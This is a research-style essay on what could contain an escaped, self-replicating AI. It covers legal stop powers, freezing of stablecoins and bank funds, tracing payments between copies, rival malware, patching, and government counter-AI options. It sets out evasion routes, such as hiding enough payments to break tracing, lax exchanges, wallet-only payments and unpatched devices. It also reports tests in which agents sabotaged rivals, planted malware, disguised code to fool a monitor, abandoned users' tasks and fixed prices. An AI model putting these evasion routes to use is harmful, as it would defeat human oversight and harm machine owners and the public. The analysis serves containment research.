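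On 27 June, people saw the activity and let it continue, so better analysis wouldn't have changed that decision. Better analysis also doesn't give anyone the authority to act. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop. Perez proposes an emergency power to order the companies that run the infrastructure to carry out a stop.

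Courts can already authorise some of this through botnet warrants when a crime is evident, but the actions against Qakbot involved seven countries and those against Sality involved four. Speeding up this international process could matter as much as better detection, because defenders who act every week can miss far more copies each time than defenders who act once a month and still contain the AI's growth.

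## Control over money

Police often need months to prepare a botnet takedown, but the issuer of a digital token can freeze money in under an hour. An AI that rents its machines has to earn money, hold it, often convert it and then spend it, and different companies control each stage.

| Stage | Who can stop the money | What usually prompts them |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | Customers, card networks, banks | A complaint or a suspicious payment |
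| Holding | Banks, issuers of dollar-backed tokens | A police request, court order, sanctions list or the company's own monitoring |
| Converting | Exchanges | A failed identity check or a link to stolen funds |
| Spending | Sellers of computing, payment companies | Doubts about the customer or the source of the money |

### Earning

A customer who pays by card can dispute the charge, and the card network may take the money back from the seller. Bank transfers are harder to reverse. In the United States, a fraud victim can report a transfer to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes what happens next. If the case meets certain criteria, a team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank, the team can ask that bank too.

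In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Thieves had tried to take $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of it. The share was 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad.

Those cases had the best chance of success. Morris notes in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* that victims reported losing $20.877 billion to all internet crime that year, so the team froze only about 3% of the total. According to Tom's Hardware, more than half of the losses, $11.366 billion, were in cryptocurrency. A bank can't recall cryptocurrency once it has left the victim's wallet.

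If an escaped AI loses a share φ of its income to freezes, its growth rate becomes

g = ((1 − φ)r − c)/K

where r is a copy's daily income, c its daily running cost and K the money needed to start another copy. In the earlier example, a copy that earns $280 a day and pays $142 in rent doubles every five days. Losing 3% of its income would lengthen that only to 5.3 days. Losing 58% would leave it $118 a day, too little for the rent. A more capable copy that earned $400 a day would survive even that loss, but would need almost four weeks to double.

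An AI that does honest work might lose much less than 3%, because its customers would have no reason to complain. It would still need a name to be paid under, but people have got round that requirement. The FBI identified dozens of companies that had been deceived into hiring workers for remote computer jobs as part of a North Korean scheme.

#### Frozen money and prevented losses

The FBI keeps a separate count of losses it prevented by warning people. In 2025 its Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, of whom 78% didn't know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That figure is less certain than the $679 million frozen, since nobody knows how much the victims would otherwise have sent. Frozen money isn't necessarily returned to victims, because a bank may hold it while a court decides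 who owns it.

Freezing an account can also prevent a later theft. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received money from a property buyer in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank remembered the earlier warning and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer. If copies of an AI shared an account, a complaint about one copy could likewise cut off the income of all of them.

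### Holding

An AI agent has no legal identity of its own, so it can't easily open a bank account. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-supporting agents to use cryptocurrency wallets, which an agent can create in a moment without giving a name. In practice, whoever has the key to a wallet controls the money in it.

The most convenient money to keep in such a wallet is a dollar-backed stablecoin, a token that a company issues and promises to exchange for a dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Unlike bitcoin, these tokens have an issuer that can block any wallet from moving them. The issuer needs only the wallet's address to do this, so anonymity doesn't protect the owner.

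The largest test so far came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* and the FBI both attribute the theft to a North Korean hacking group. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether made its first large freeze 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle followed three minutes later. Together they had frozen about $1.8 billion by then, and Tether froze more later. The table combines token figures from White's *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen* with the FBI's figures for bank transfers.

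| Money taken | Amount | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers within the US, FBI cases, 2025 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Bank transfers abroad, FBI cases, 2025 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| USDT stolen from Binance | $1,768 million | At least $1,567 million | 89% |
| USDC stolen from Binance | $823 million | About $800 million | 97% |

The thieves kept more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoins, together worth about $2.4 billion. Neither currency has an issuer that can freeze it, but whoever runs a network can sometimes move assets out of wallets that look independent. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the security council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the thieves' key.

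Binance knew immediately what it had lost and where it had gone, but an escaped AI's wallet would look like millions of others until somebody linked it to the AI, which could take months. Even then, a freeze might not do much damage. Suppose each copy keeps a week's rent, $994, in tokens, and issuers freeze 44% of the AI's savings, the share frozen after the Binance theft. Each copy would lose $437 on average, which a copy with a surplus of $138 a day would earn back in just over three days. A freeze would do far more damage if copies only broke even or all depended on one wallet.

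Tether freezes funds in response to police requests, the American sanctions list and its own analysis of suspicious payments, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*. Police can often get a freeze before any formal court case. By contrast, BlockEden.xyz (2026) reported in March that Circle froze funds only when a court, regulator or sanctions list required it, and that it had frozen $109 million in total. Seven months later, Circle froze more than seven times as much in one evening, and it seems unlikely that a court could have ordered that within 40 minutes.

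Tether had frozen about $4.2 billion in USDT by February, when more than $180 billion was in circulation (Yellow, *Tether Has Frozen $4.2B In USDT Over Crime Links*). By mid-November the total had passed $7 billion (채, 2026, *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*). The Binance theft would account for more than half of the increase. Tether has also joined the Tron network and the tracing company Chainalysis in a group that aims to freeze criminal funds before anyone reports them, but the group has no proven results yet.

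Freezing funds before anyone complains is the version of this control most likely to catch an AI with satisfied customers, but also the most likely to affect the wrong people. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets frozen after the Binance theft didn't belong to the thieves, even though the stolen money was in plain view.

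#### The law on freezing tokens

The GENIUS Act, the main American law on dollar-backed tokens, takes effect on 18 January 2027. In October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, issued most of its rules under the Act. These cover matters such as reserves and customers' right to get their dollars back, but not money laundering or sanctions, which fall under a separate set of rules (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026)).

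In April, the Treasury agencies FinCEN and OFAC proposed rules on freezing stablecoins in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). Issuers would need the technical means to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that they would also have to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer. Some orders would apply to tokens that the issuer sold long ago and that other people have since traded, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

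WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) notes that an issuer would have to act on an order only if it identified the token or wallet with "reasonable particularity". An order to freeze "the AI's money" would presumably be too vague, but one that listed addresses would be specific enough. The duties would begin 12 months after the final rule, according to Greenberg Traurig, so even a rule issued this month would not bind issuers until December 2027.

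None of this was written with escaped AIs in mind, and a lawful order needs a legal basis. A court can easily find that basis if the AI commits theft or uses a false identity. If the AI only writes software for willing customers, the basis is less clear, and defenders might have to rely on an issuer's own judgement.

### Converting

After the Binance theft, the thieves swapped what they had taken for assets that no issuer could freeze. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that they had moved $175 million into bitcoin by 7 November. To turn such assets into ordinary money, a thief usually has to go through an exchange, which can check the customer's identity, see where the coins came from and refuse them.

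The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges and other companies to block payments from them. By then the thieves had made thousands of apparently automated transactions, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), TRM's Ari Redbord says further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time for authorities to secure it.

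Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, have to use exchanges too. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had seized about $1.1 million from a ransom paid to the BlackSuit gang in 2023. The money had moved in and out of an exchange account until the exchange froze it, nine months after the victim paid.

Some exchanges may cooperate with criminals. In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities took down Garantex, a Russian exchange that criminals favoured, and froze more than $26 million. According to the U.S. Treasury, Garantex's operators set up a replacement called Grinex and moved customers' funds there. An escaped AI could use a lax exchange, just as it could use a lax cloud provider, but other exchanges may refuse money that has passed through a lax one.

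An AI might not need to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and some cloud companies also accept it. The seller then has to convert it instead, because it pays for chips and electricity mostly in ordinary money. If the seller's exchange refuses coins linked to a known AI, the seller has a strong reason to refuse them too.

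### Spending

Most computing is still sold only to people who pay by card or bank transfer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, conclude that cryptocurrency is little used for payments in general. They see more promise in payments by AI agents, partly because these can avoid a financial system built on the assumption that a human owns every account. They also list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining cryptocurrency and AI.

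Payment companies are now writing rules for AI agents that buy things. Under Google's AP2 standard, the user signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, and a seller or card company can check that record. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can use its system for agent payments. Both approaches tie the agent to an accountable person or company. An escaped AI would need to deceive or recruit such a person or company, or steal someone's authority to pay.

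Under the x402 standard, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, an agent needs only a funded wallet, with no account or name. The seller's computer replies to a request with a price, the agent sends tokens, and the seller delivers. Sellers can add their own checks, and the tokens are usually dollar-backed ones that the issuer can freeze. Still, if a lot of computing went on sale this way, spending would become the easiest of the four stages for an escaped AI.

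### Billions already get through

Crime is the best evidence that money might be a weak limit on an escaped AI's growth. American victims reported losing more than $17.7 billion to internet fraud in 2025, up from $16 billion in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI's first count of fraud involving AI came to almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The $893 million would pay the rent of 7,000 copies, about $1 million a day, for nearly two and a half years.

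North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and April 2026, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026). They roughly doubled that total in one night in October, despite nine years of efforts to trace and freeze stolen funds.

Income from ransomware has been easier to reduce. Chainalysis initially estimated ransom payments at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, the year police took over the servers of LockBit, then a leading gang. But more victims were also refusing to pay, so it's difficult to tell how much of the fall was due to police action. Gangs also reorganise. The FBI counted 63 new types of ransomware in 2025, and researchers at Cisco, a network company, thought that former members of the BlackSuit gang had probably already started another one.

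An escaped AI could also avoid these controls by keeping its savings in bitcoin or ether, or by using stolen computing, which needs no payment. If it held bitcoin or ether, a fall in the market would leave it less money for rent. An AI that held a week's rent in ether would lose about half a day's worth if ether fell by 7.8%, as Basis Desk showed it had on 5 November. Stolen computing would put the AI back on machines whose owners may notice it.

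The main counterargument is that stealing money is easier than spending it on hardware. More than three weeks after the Binance theft, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the thieves, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). They had sent only $149 million, about 6% of the two amounts combined, through services that mix many people's bitcoin payments to hide whose coins are whose. The thieves may be waiting, but they have far more money than they can easily use.

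This reply is strongest against an AI that wants to own its machines. If an H100 costs $25,000, the 14,000 chips that 7,000 copies need would cost $350 million, and few sellers would accept such an order from an unknown buyer. Renting the same chips would take 7,000 daily payments of $142, none of which would look large, so the limit depends on whether investigators can connect the payments.

### Tracing money between copies

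The FBI's figures suggest that the size of a transfer has little effect on the share banks freeze once someone has reported the crime. Cases involving people over 60 averaged about $102,000, and banks froze 50% of that money. Cases at organisations in critical sectors, such as energy and health care, averaged $399,000, with 56% frozen. Transfers abroad averaged about $1 million, with 52% frozen. These groups also differ in other ways, which could affect the comparison.

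The number of copies may matter more, because each new copy needs money to start. If the copy that made it sends the week's rent, that payment links their two wallets in the permanent record of a public blockchain. With 7,000 copies, 6,999 such payments would connect them all, so an investigator who found one wallet and could follow every payment would find the whole population.

Suppose instead that investigators can trace only a share of these payments, because the rest pass through services that hide the connection. If every existing copy is equally likely to produce the next one, the average number of copies investigators reach from a randomly chosen wallet is as follows.

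| Share of starting payments they can follow | Copies reached, out of 700 | Copies reached, out of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 7,000 |
| 90% | 250 | 1,600 |
| 70% | 36 | 95 |
| 50% | 7 | 9 |

If investigators can trace 90% of payments, tracing provides strong negative feedback on growth, because each discovery exposes over six times as many copies when the population is ten times larger. If they can trace only 50%, a discovery exposes almost no more copies in a larger population than in a smaller one. An AI therefore only has to hide enough payments to break its family tree into small pieces. The calculation leaves out other links between copies, such as shared customers or suppliers, which would help investigators. It also assumes that investigators can act on every wallet they reach, including those that hold bitcoin.

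If copies shared one wallet, new copies wouldn't need a starting payment. Qu and colleagues describe one such arrangement, in which the AI's original developer also has access to the wallet and can stop the copies by withdrawing the money. If the wallet held dollar-backed tokens, their issuer could also stop the copies by freezing it.

#### Better evasion and better tracing

A more capable AI could manage thousands of wallets without the mistakes people make when they're tired or greedy. Investigators are already automating their tracing. Within five days of the Binance theft, the tracing company Elliptic had identified 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). Elliptic knew where to start, however. The report also found no evidence that AI agents had made the thieves' decisions, so the case doesn't yet test tracing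 against a capable AI.

Allen and colleagues find that AI-based analysis of cryptocurrency works best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Investigators have years of data on thieves but almost none on an escaped AI, and this lack of data would probably help the AI at first. Public blockchains partly offset that advantage over time, because investigators can apply better methods to old payments, which the AI can't go back and hide.

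Some of these controls work even if the AI is cleverer than the people enforcing them. Once an issuer has blocked a wallet, its owner can't move the tokens, however skilled it is, and an AI still needs dollars to buy from a seller who accepts nothing else. Capability helps the AI most before it runs into these controls, by letting it earn money in ways that nobody reports.

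## Competition from other AIs

How much rival AIs slow an escaped AI's growth depends on how capable they are compared with it. The rivals could be programs that take over the same machines, AI that defenders use to repair those machines, newer models that do everything better, or altered copies of the escaped AI.

### Rivals for the same machines

Criminals' programs have competed for machines since the early 2000s. Mirai, a botnet that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers in 2016, killed rival programs on each device and closed the network ports they could use to return. After its code became public, other criminals built their own versions, which removed each other from devices. On cloud servers, programs that mine cryptocurrency often shut down other miners, because two miners sharing a processor each earn less.

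When a rival evicts an escaped AI from a machine, the rival takes control and the machine stays hijacked. Rivals can therefore keep an escaped AI small without making anyone's devices safer.

Suppose a rival program already occupies a share x of the machines. Each copy of the AI, and each copy of the rival, makes g attempts a day that would succeed on a free machine. On a machine that the other side holds, the AI succeeds in a share w of its attempts and the rival in a share v. Owners clean up a share d of hijacked machines each day. While the AI is still rare, its growth rate is

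g(1 − x) + gx(w − v) − d

If the rival has reached its own ceiling, g(1 − x) equals d, so the AI's growth rate is gx(w − v). With g at 0.139 and d at 0.05, the rival holds 64% of the machines. A newly arrived AI would double every eight days if it had no rival. Against this rival, it doubles every 16 days if w is 50 percentage points higher than v, and every 78 days if w is 10 points higher. If w is lower than v, the AI dies out.

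Only the difference between w and v matters. If both sides get better at evicting each other by the same amount, the AI grows no faster. The first to take over a device has an advantage because it can block the route it used to get in, which lowers w for everyone who comes later. That advantage can be brief. Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it and left the device open to rivals again. A police action against one botnet can reopen competition for many devices at once, as when the seizure of Rapper Bot made room for Aisuru and Kimwolf.

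### Anthropic's three-agent test

AI agents can end up fighting each other without being told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test with three agents running on the same Claude model. Each had its own virtual machine and was told to rewrite a program on a fourth, shared machine in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), so at most one agent could finish its job. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

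Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing programs, and planted harmful code made to look like another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware. One agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

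Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents often apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set.

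SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before negotiating with them, so greater capability didn't simply make the agents more peaceful.

The test is weak evidence about how escaped AIs would compete. The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they didn't have to break in, and they were fighting over a piece of work rather than the computing power that kept them running. They could also appeal to a human who had authority over all of them, which two escaped AIs couldn't do. But the results still count against relying on rivals to contain an escaped AI, since the newest model nearly always found a way to stop fighting.

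### Defenders' AI that fixes flaws

Defenders' AI can compete with an escaped AI indirectly, by fixing the flaws that the escaped AI would use to break into machines. Whether this reduces the number of vulnerable machines depends on how fast people act on what the defenders' AI finds.

Finding flaws is no longer the hard part. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, this year, up from under 20% at the start of 2025. In April the company began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain the code. The table compares its counts for 22 May (preserved in Openwall, 2026)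 and 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The November totals would have been higher if Anthropic hadn't stopped counting duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Outside experts had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. About 30,000 more hadn't reached them.

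*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a fix rate of 4%, compared with 12% on Anthropic's own count. The ledger may be out of date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a VulnCheck researcher, describes a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard listed 421. On either count, about nine in ten of the reported flaws were still open.

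These numbers cover only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Large companies seem to be fixing more flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

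Many of the open flaws may not matter much. Of the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and reported attacks that used only two of them.

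That figure may be low partly because turning a flaw into a working attack used to take a lot of skilled work, which AI is making cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It used them to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Renting two H100s to run one copy of an escaped AI for a week costs about the same, and every other copy could reuse the attack. A published fix can therefore help an escaped AI break into computers until their owners install it.

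#### Does patching keep up?

Fixing flaws one at a time reduces the number of vulnerable machines slowly, because a machine is safe only if the AI knows no way into it. If the AI knows 20 flaws, each present on 5% of machines independently of the others, it can break into 64% of machines.

| Share of the 20 flaws that owners have fixed | Machines the AI can still enter |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 12% | 59% |
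| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |

The AI loses hardly any targets at the fix rate Anthropic reports for open-source software, and it would regain them by finding three more flaws of the same kind.

Defenders also need to find the same flaws as the AI. Anthropic used one model, Mythos Preview, to search 15 open-source projects in two ways. A team of 45 agents sharing a message board found 266 flaws, and agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21. Only 12 flaws were on both lists. If defenders had used the team and fixed everything it found, an attacker using the separate agents would still have had nine flaws left, or 254 if the two sides had swapped methods. The team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code, so the side with more compute for searching has an advantage. The side with the better model also has an advantage, since a similar team running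 on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

AI is currently finding flaws in open-source software much faster than people are fixing them. On phones, browsers and cloud services whose makers install updates automatically, flaws may well be getting fixed faster than they are found, but there isn't enough public data to be sure. Patching has no effect on old TV boxes and routers that no longer get updates. An escaped AI facing good patching would probably end up on unpatched machines like these, which tend to have little memory.

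The number of copies does affect patching in one way, because the more copies use a secret flaw, the sooner somebody notices and fixes it. A large population therefore uses up its secret flaws faster than a small one. But once a flaw is fixed, it stops working for every copy at once, which hurts an AI that relies on one way in far more than an AI that knows twenty.

### Falling behind newer models

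Even if nobody attacks it, an escaped AI has to compete with models that keep improving. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it could keep up.

Sceptics argue that to stay relevant, an escaped AI would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with far less computing. The more work its copies did, the easier they would be to find. The gap in computing would indeed be huge. The 7,000 copies in the earlier example use 14,000 H100s, between 0.6% and 1.4% of the computing Google DeepMind had in late 2025, and they need nearly all of it to earn enough to pay for renting the chips.

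The other side largely accepts this as long as the laboratories keep working at full speed. But it worries that governments and companies may one day want to slow AI development because it has become too dangerous, and that an escaped AI wouldn't slow down with them. The AI would need only a moderate ability to improve itself to get ahead of laboratories that had paused, and it would be harder to track than a company, which has employees. A rough guess from this side is that capable escaped AIs would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

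The sceptics reply that a world organised enough to pause the laboratories could also cut escaped AIs off from most computing. That seems only partly right, because a government can inspect a few laboratories with very large data centres much more easily than thousands of small rentals. Still, cutting an AI off from most of its computing is easier than finding every copy, and might be enough to stop it from training better versions of itself.

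#### Borrowed progress

An escaped AI might not have to do its own research, because it could download each new open-weight model as it came out. It would then be only as far behind the best closed models as open-weight models are. Epoch AI estimated in October that this gap was six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

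An AI that had stolen the best closed model would start out as capable as the laboratories' best models, and open-weight models would catch up with it in about half a year. After that, it would do better to switch to a newer model, but it is less clear whether it would want to. An agent whose aims are written in its notes can give those notes to a new model, much as the small agents built on OpenClaw could. If its aims come from its weights, switching means handing everything over to a model that may not share them.

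The newer models may also be less likely to refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a safety evaluation. By contrast, refusals had stopped a large share of the copying attempts in the Palisade test.

If developers stopped publishing weights, an escaped AI that couldn't improve itself would fall another month behind every month. Its earnings would fall first, because lawful services would undercut it. But a population that doubles every five days would double 36 times in six months if nothing else stopped it, so it would reach some other limit long before it became outdated. Falling behind is a more serious threat to a population that grows slowly, or one that has reached its maximum size and has to defend its place against better searchers.

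Someone could release an agent built on a newer model, and it could take over the machines and customers of an older escaped AI. The older AI would then have fewer copies, but the total number of escaped copies might not fall.

### Altered copies

Copying a file of weights normally produces an exact duplicate, so the copies of an AI don't mutate the way living things do. They can still become different as they collect different notes, take on different jobs, retrain their weights or move to different models. In the earlier example, a population at its ceiling of 13,900 replaces about 1,900 copies a day. If one new copy in 10,000 ends up with different aims, one appears about every five days.

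Most of these changes would have no effect on growth or would slow it. A change that speeds up growth would spread slowly. A version that copies itself 10% faster than the rest, starting from 1% of the population, would take about 11 months to make up half of it. In that time, copies that still have the original aims, if the AI has anything like aims, could notice the change and try to suppress it.

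AIs with the same weights can still come into conflict. The agents in Anthropic's three-agent test differed only in their instructions, and that was enough to make them fight. Identical agents cooperated readily when their interests matched. Anthropic put between three and eight of them in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without one they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

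Copies can also get in each other's way because they are too similar. In an Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They all repeatedly resubmitted their requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of their shared project. The first version of the Code Red worm had a similar problem. If an escaped AI's copies independently choose the same targets, they will waste a growing share of their attempts as they multiply. This negative feedback is fairly weak, because using a message board or choosing targets at random would be enough to spread the copies out.

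### When rivals would ally

Whether two escaped AIs fight should depend a lot on what limits their growth. If machines are scarce, each AI can grow by taking machines from the other. If defenders are limiting both AIs, winning a fight gains an AI little, because defenders will remove the extra copies. The fight would also crash machines and alert their owners. Both AIs would then do better to leave each other alone, or to warn each other about defenders' searches.

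A careless rival is the exception, because an investigator who catches it may learn how to catch another AI that uses the same hosts and methods. The more careful AI would benefit if the careless one became quieter or disappeared, and might even report it to the police.

Small groups have a further reason to join forces. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, agents that pool their discoveries grow only when there are more than about 463 of them. Two rival groups of 250 would both shrink, but they would grow if they merged. Groups with different strengths would gain even more, because one that was good at breaking into systems could sell access to one that was good at earning money.

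The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated in roughly this way. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents used attacks that others had posted on their message board, and that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report the group or stop it. Those agents had similar models and tasks, so they had little to disagree about. An alliance between strangers would be harder to maintain, because neither side could take the other to court. In the simulated vending market, one model soon broke a price agreement it had suggested.

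An alliance also needs partners with somewhat similar capabilities. An AI that can take a rival's machines at little risk has no reason to share them, unless the rival has something the AI can't take by force, such as a good reputation with customers. A large difference in capability would therefore make conflict more likely but shorter, and would leave one strong population instead of two weak ones.

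### Fighting an AI with another AI

Governments might deliberately try to create a rival AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

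Two of the options would attack the AI's infrastructure. The more drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The effect is very uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it to a tenth, and data centres may be especially well protected. The explosions could also wreck the power grid that people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate.

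The other option is to shut down the internet. The easiest way might be to switch off the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run most of them. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly or keep its own list. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Any shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down its copies without using the internet to coordinate.

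Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The simpler kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power on pointless calculations, leaving the escaped AI nothing to run on. It would have to be good at breaking into machines and able to adapt as the escaped AI fought back. Ideally, it would have an off switch for use after the crisis, but the escaped AI might find the switch and use it.

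Vermin would have a big advantage over an escaped AI because they are smaller. Like the Slammer worm, they wouldn't have to carry a large file of weights, so they could occupy most free machines before the AI arrived. The AI would then have to be better at evicting vermin than they were at evicting it, and the owners would lose the use of their machines whichever won.

The more ambitious tool is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would follow the escaped AI from machine to machine and delete it. A crude version appeared in 2003, when someone released the Welchia worm. It deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms used, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

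A hunter that can adapt would be more useful and more dangerous. Vermeer's main concern is that it might be impossible to build one that can beat an unrestrained AI and also stay under human control, since the hunter would have restrictions that its opponent doesn't. In Anthropic's three-agent test, agents on Mythos 5 nearly always made peace with their rivals, and in some runs they abandoned their users' instructions to do it. A hunter with that disposition might reach an agreement with the AI it was supposed to delete.

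The hunter could have far more computing power than the escaped AI. A government could assign whole data centres to the hunt, while the escaped AI has to gather machines as defenders search for it. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if capability in such a contest depends on computing power. By the figures above, a hunter with a tenth of Google DeepMind's chips would have at least seven times as many as an escaped AI with 7,000 copies.

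A hunter also doesn't have to spread by itself. Cloud companies could run one on their own machines, and other owners could let it onto theirs, which would avoid most of the legal trouble and much of the risk of losing control of it. But it would miss the devices that nobody maintains, where an escaped AI would face the least competition from anything except other malware.
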